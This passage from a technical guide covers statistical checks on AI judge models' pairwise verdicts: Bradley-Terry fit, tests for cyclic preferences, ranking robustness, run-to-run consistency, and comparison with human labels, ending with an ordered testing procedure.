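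The negative loss differences support Bradley-Terry less than they seem to. The model estimates 19 scores for 20 language models, while the raw win rates are 190 separate estimates and therefore noisier. If the verdicts were independent, a correct Bradley-Terry model would have a lower loss than the raw win rates by roughly 0.02 per verdict when fitted on 20 graphs, and by 0.01 when fitted on 40. The observed differences are much smaller, which suggests some misfit, though ties and the similarity of paraphrased prompts make the expected differences rough. Bradley-Terry's advantage from having fewer scores to estimate also makes the threshold of 0.02 lenient. With 20 graphs, a misfit as large as the one in the example would only just reach it.

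### Lack-of-fit tests and a Bayesian alternative

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, give a formal test of whether the cyclic component is zero. For each pair, they square the gap between the average outcome and the difference in least-squares scores, multiply by the number of comparisons, and add up the results over all pairs. In a balanced design, this sum equals the squared size of the cyclic component times the number of comparisons per pair. They derive how large the sum would be by chance if the cyclic component were zero.

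Their main results are for graded outcomes, such as the probability a judge model assigns to each answer, but they also discuss an extension to plain wins and losses. If we treat the example's verdicts as outcomes of +½ and −½ with a common variance, the statistic is about 61 on three degrees of freedom, close to the deviance of 54.

The test can detect much weaker patterns than the Kendall-Smith count of circular triads can. In one simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, Singh and Davidov planted two overlapping cycles. Their test detected the misfit in 82% of runs, while the Kendall-Smith count detected it in 8%, barely above its intended false-alarm rate. Thirty items form 4,060 triples, so two planted cycles hardly change the number of circular ones. A version of the count that uses margins detected the misfit in 50% of runs.

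Unbalanced designs need more care. When neighbouring items had 20 comparisons per pair and most others had only two or three, the same test detected a planted cycle in 11% of runs. Restricting the test to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised this to 68%, because the sparse pairs had added mostly noise. But this helped because the cycle lay among the well-covered pairs, which a developer can't know in advance. As the pool of items grows, a test of the whole pool also eventually becomes unable to detect a fixed number of cycles. For that case, Singh and Davidov test a small group of suspected items. The developer has to name the group before looking at the verdicts, since picking the most cyclic-looking items afterwards would produce false alarms.

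A test can work only if the compared pairs contain a loop. Singh and Davidov prove that the statistic is always zero without one, as on any leaderboard that compares models only with a single baseline. They state the requirement as a complete triple, but the ring of four answers shows that a longer loop can also be enough.

Rejecting the single score doesn't prove that the preferences are cyclic. Singh and Davidov reject it for all nine professional basketball seasons they tested, but their model has no term for home advantage, so an uneven split of home games could contribute to the misfit. Position bias could also contribute to misfit in AI verdicts if some pairs appear more often in one order than in the other.

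The Bayesian model of Okahara and colleagues estimates the misfit instead of testing for it. It models the log-odds of each pair as the sum of a score difference, a cyclic term and the effect of any measured property of the pair. A prior pulls the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data clearly support them, so one model covers both transitive and cyclic judges. The model returns the probability that weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity holds.

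With separate flat priors on the six win rates, the probability that the true majorities in the example form the cycle is about 98%. A prior that favours small cyclic terms would usually lower this figure. A probability is more useful here than a yes-or-no answer because the cycle depends on a single 60 to 40 result.

The measured properties can help explain a cycle only if they belong to the pair rather than to each answer separately. How often one answer was shown first can therefore help, but a difference in length can't, because it is a difference between two scores, one for each answer. The model also returns a ranking in blocks, separating items only where the data support it. Okahara and colleagues applied the model to dominance among animals, not to AI judges, and it does not allow for tied verdicts.

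### Whether the ranking survives small changes

A ranking can fit the verdicts well and still depend on a few of them. The simplest check is to resample the data with replacement and compute the ranking again. In the example, A overtakes B in about one in eight resamples. On a leaderboard, the developer should resample whole prompts, keeping all verdicts on a prompt together, because those verdicts tend to share the same errors. Huang, Sun and Yang similarly keep all paraphrases of a question on the same side of the split in their held-out test.

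Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, look for the worst case instead. They call a leaderboard robust at a given level if no subset of the comparisons up to that size changes its top places when removed. Trying every subset would take too long, so their method works in three steps:

1. For two models with close scores, estimate how much each comparison contributes to the gap between them.
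2. Remove the comparisons that contribute most, up to the limit.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores again and check whether the order has changed.

The refit confirms every change the method reports, but the estimate in the first step can miss some changes. The check takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 comparisons.

Removing 0.003% of the human votes, about two in 60,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-Bench were notably more robust, and Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert raters and carefully written prompts. Across the leaderboards they tested, rankings from AI judges were not systematically more or less fragile than rankings from human votes.

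In the example, dropping 16 of B's 30 wins over A, or 2.7% of the verdicts, puts A first. Removing the cycle requires dropping 21 of C's wins over A, and even then the scores would still fit badly. Fragility mostly reflects how close two scores are, so a narrow lead is fragile even if the verdicts are transitive. A wide lead in win totals can also be robust while the majorities form a cycle. The test is most useful for finding the verdicts that decide a close ranking, so that a person can read them.

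Repeating the judge's calls in the same order and in the swapped order, as described for sorted lists, tests whether the judge would give the same verdicts again. Resampling can't test this because it only reuses the existing verdicts.

Comparing aggregation methods takes little extra work, but the methods need to use different information from the verdicts. In a balanced design, win totals and Bradley-Terry always give the same order, so their agreement is no evidence that a single score represents the verdicts. In the example, the methods clearly disagree, with the Kemeny ranking putting A first, Bradley-Terry putting B first, and Copeland scores tying A, B and C. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. In simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, Rank Centrality, Bradley-Terry and win totals gave nearly identical results, but the simulated verdicts came from a Bradley-Terry model,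 under which all three should find the same order.

### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

Pokharel and colleagues argue that developers should measure a judge's consistency within one run separately from its agreement between runs. A judge that picks a random ranking for each run and follows it has ζ = 1 every time, though its runs agree only by chance, while a judge that returns the same cyclic verdicts in every run has a low ζ and perfect agreement.

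The four-answer example can show the first pattern. If in each pass the judge follows one of the six rankings given earlier, ζ is always 1, but Kendall's correlation between two passes averages 0.24. If the judge instead draws each verdict independently at the same win rates, the correlation still averages 0.24, but ζ averages 0.57.

In simulations, ζ and the correlation between rankings from two runs rise together, but neither determines the other. At ζ = 0.5, the correlation was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item is in more comparisons when the pool is larger. With 30 items and a fixed set of verdicts, the correlation between rankings from two random samples of the pairs rose from 0.55 when each sample held 20% of the pairs to 1 when each held all of them. It must be 1 in that last case because both rankings use the same verdicts. The estimate of ζ stayed at about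 0.86 throughout.

Pokharel and colleagues then tested three small open models on decisions where a rank has consequences. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 8B. They compared households seeking housing support in St Louis and patients arriving at an emergency department. For each data set, the researchers drew two independent samples of 40% of the pairs, presented in random order, and computed one ranking from each sample. The table gives the average ζ, followed by Kendall's correlation between the two rankings.

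| Data set | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| 698 families | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ on all three data sets, and on a fourth data set of 325 single adults. Qwen had the best agreement between runs on all four, even though its ζ was the lowest on three and in the middle on the other. A developer who measured only ζ would therefore choose Llama, while one who measured only agreement between runs would choose Qwen.

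The difference in ζ is large. About 5% of Qwen's triples on families were circular, compared with about 3% of Llama's. Qwen's lead in agreement is clear on families, where its two rankings differed on the order of 3.5% of the pairs, compared with 6% for Llama's. But Qwen leads by only about 0.001 on young people and on emergency patients, and with a single pair of runs per judge, a lead that small could easily be chance.

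The agreement between runs also depends on which pairs were sampled. Each run used a different sample, so the rankings could differ even if the judge never changed a verdict. About 16% of the pairs fall into both samples by chance, and comparing the verdicts on those pairs would show how often each judge gives the same verdict twice. This would also test whether Qwen repeats its contradictions, which is one plausible explanation for its results. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the second language model that extracted each decision from the judge's text. For households, the published instructions told this model to extract who was selected for transitional housing, but the judge had to say who was more vulnerable.

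Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed constant as the number of items grew, whereas it falls steeply in their simulated Bradley-Terry model, where each additional item widens the range of quality. They conclude that the judges' errors don't become rarer as the gap between items widens, but their method can't show this because they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of one data set. Every triple is equally likely to enter such a subset, so the expected share stays constant for any judge.

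They advise first having the judge compare every pair in a small sample, such as 435 pairs for 30 items, and computing ζ. If ζ is high but two runs disagree, more comparisons will help. If ζ is low, they expect that no amount of additional data will help. That is true if the contradictions are stable. If the contradictions come from random error between answers of different quality, repeating each comparison and taking the majority will raise ζ, so a developer should try this on the small sample before rejecting the judge.

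### Checks against human labels and known answers

Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring X to Y are proportional to the length of X minus the length of Y. Its win rates then fit Bradley-Terry exactly, its log-odds have no cyclic component, and with enough comparisons its ranking stays the same when comparisons are repeated, the order of the options is swapped, or the data are resampled. The judge passes every internal test even though it measures only length. Huang, Sun and Yang warn that their diagnostics can't detect a judge with a stable bias, and Pokharel and colleagues say the same of theirs. The second study had priority scores from standard assessments for its households and patients, but it used them only to choose its samples and did not test whether the judges agreed with them.

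Agreement between aggregation methods doesn't help either, since all of them can do no better than chance, as happened with Mistral-Small's verdicts on summaries.

A useful check is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on individual pairs, including the pairs in the judge's cycles. In the example, the most informative pairs are A against B, B against C and C against A. If people's verdicts form the same cycle, no ranking represents either set of verdicts. If people clearly prefer A to C, the judge's verdict on that pair is probably an error. Ties in the human labels would suggest that the three answers are about equally good.

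Where human labels are scarce, a developer can replace some of them with comparisons whose correct verdict is already known. The developer can insert a factual error into an answer and see whether the judge prefers the original, or pad an answer with repetition and see whether its win rate rises. An exact copy of an answer should win half of its comparisons with the original, averaged over both presentation orders.

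Gupta and Kumar used human grades to attach an error range to a judge's grades from 1 to 5. On half of the data, they measured how far the judge's grades were from the human ones and found the distance that covered about 90% of those errors. The range for each new grade includes every grade within that distance. For fluency and consistency, the ranges contained almost all five grades for all four judges, so a judge's grade gave very little information about the human grade. For relevance, the ranges were narrower, at about three grades. Fluency and consistency also had the largest shares of documents with a cycle, so the error ranges and the cycles pointed to the same weak criteria, although the comparison covers only four criteria.

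Gupta and Kumar also recommend using the width of the range as a warning for individual answers, but the evidence for this use is weaker. The allowed distance is the same for every answer with a given judge and criterion. The width therefore varies only because the scale ends at 1 and 5, so a grade of 5 gets a narrower range than a grade of 3 however hard the document is. The correlation between width and actual error was 0.58 with all criteria pooled, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within individual criteria, so most of the pooled figure probably reflects differences between criteria.

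### An order for the tests, and what to do when one fails

The cheap tests come first, because their results decide whether the later ones are worth running:

1. **Design the comparisons so that a cycle could appear.** Compare all pairs, or a random sample of pairs that contains many complete triples. Show each pair in both orders, and repeat enough comparisons to estimate win rates. For four answers like those in the example, that means about 20 comparisons per pair.
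2. **Report the judge's basic behaviour.** This includes the share of ties, the share of verdicts that change on an identical repeat, and the share that change when the answers swap places.
3. **Report the cycles.** Give the number of circular triads and ζ, together with the number of items and the chance level.
4. **Report the fit.** Give the cyclic share, the deviance with its degrees of freedom, the largest residuals and the held-out loss. State how many comparisons each pair had.
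5. **Report the stability.** Resample the prompts, find how few verdicts change the top place, and compare Bradley-Terry with a method that uses majorities, such as the Kemeny ranking.
6. **Report agreement with people or known answers,** pair by pair and separately for the pairs in cycles.

What a failure calls for depends on which test failed.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Verdicts change on identical repeats | repeat the comparisons and test the majorities again |
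| Verdicts change when the answers swap places | average both orders, and test again |
| The scores fit badly but the majorities contain no cycle | keep the ranking that agrees with the majorities, and publish the win-rate matrix so that nobody has to infer single results from the scores |
| A cycle survives repeats and swaps | put its members in one tier, and publish their win rates |
| Resampling or dropping a few verdicts changes the order | show the items as tied |
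| The judge disagrees with people or known answers | don't use its verdicts, however consistent they are |

In the example, this procedure would put A, B and C in the first tier and D in the second, with the table of win rates beside the tiers. A reader choosing between A and B can see that A won 70% of its comparisons with B, which no single list of scores shows.

A program can't run these tests on each group of answers during training, because the judge usually compares each pair only once or twice. Before training starts, a developer can instead have the judge repeatedly compare the answers in a few hundred groups to see how often cycles persist. The choice of reward method matters little if cycles are rare, but if they are common, it is safer to give all the answers in a cycle the same reward. A, B and C would get equal rewards and D a lower one, so the policy would still learn to avoid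 D. A group that consists only of a cycle would contribute nothing to the update.
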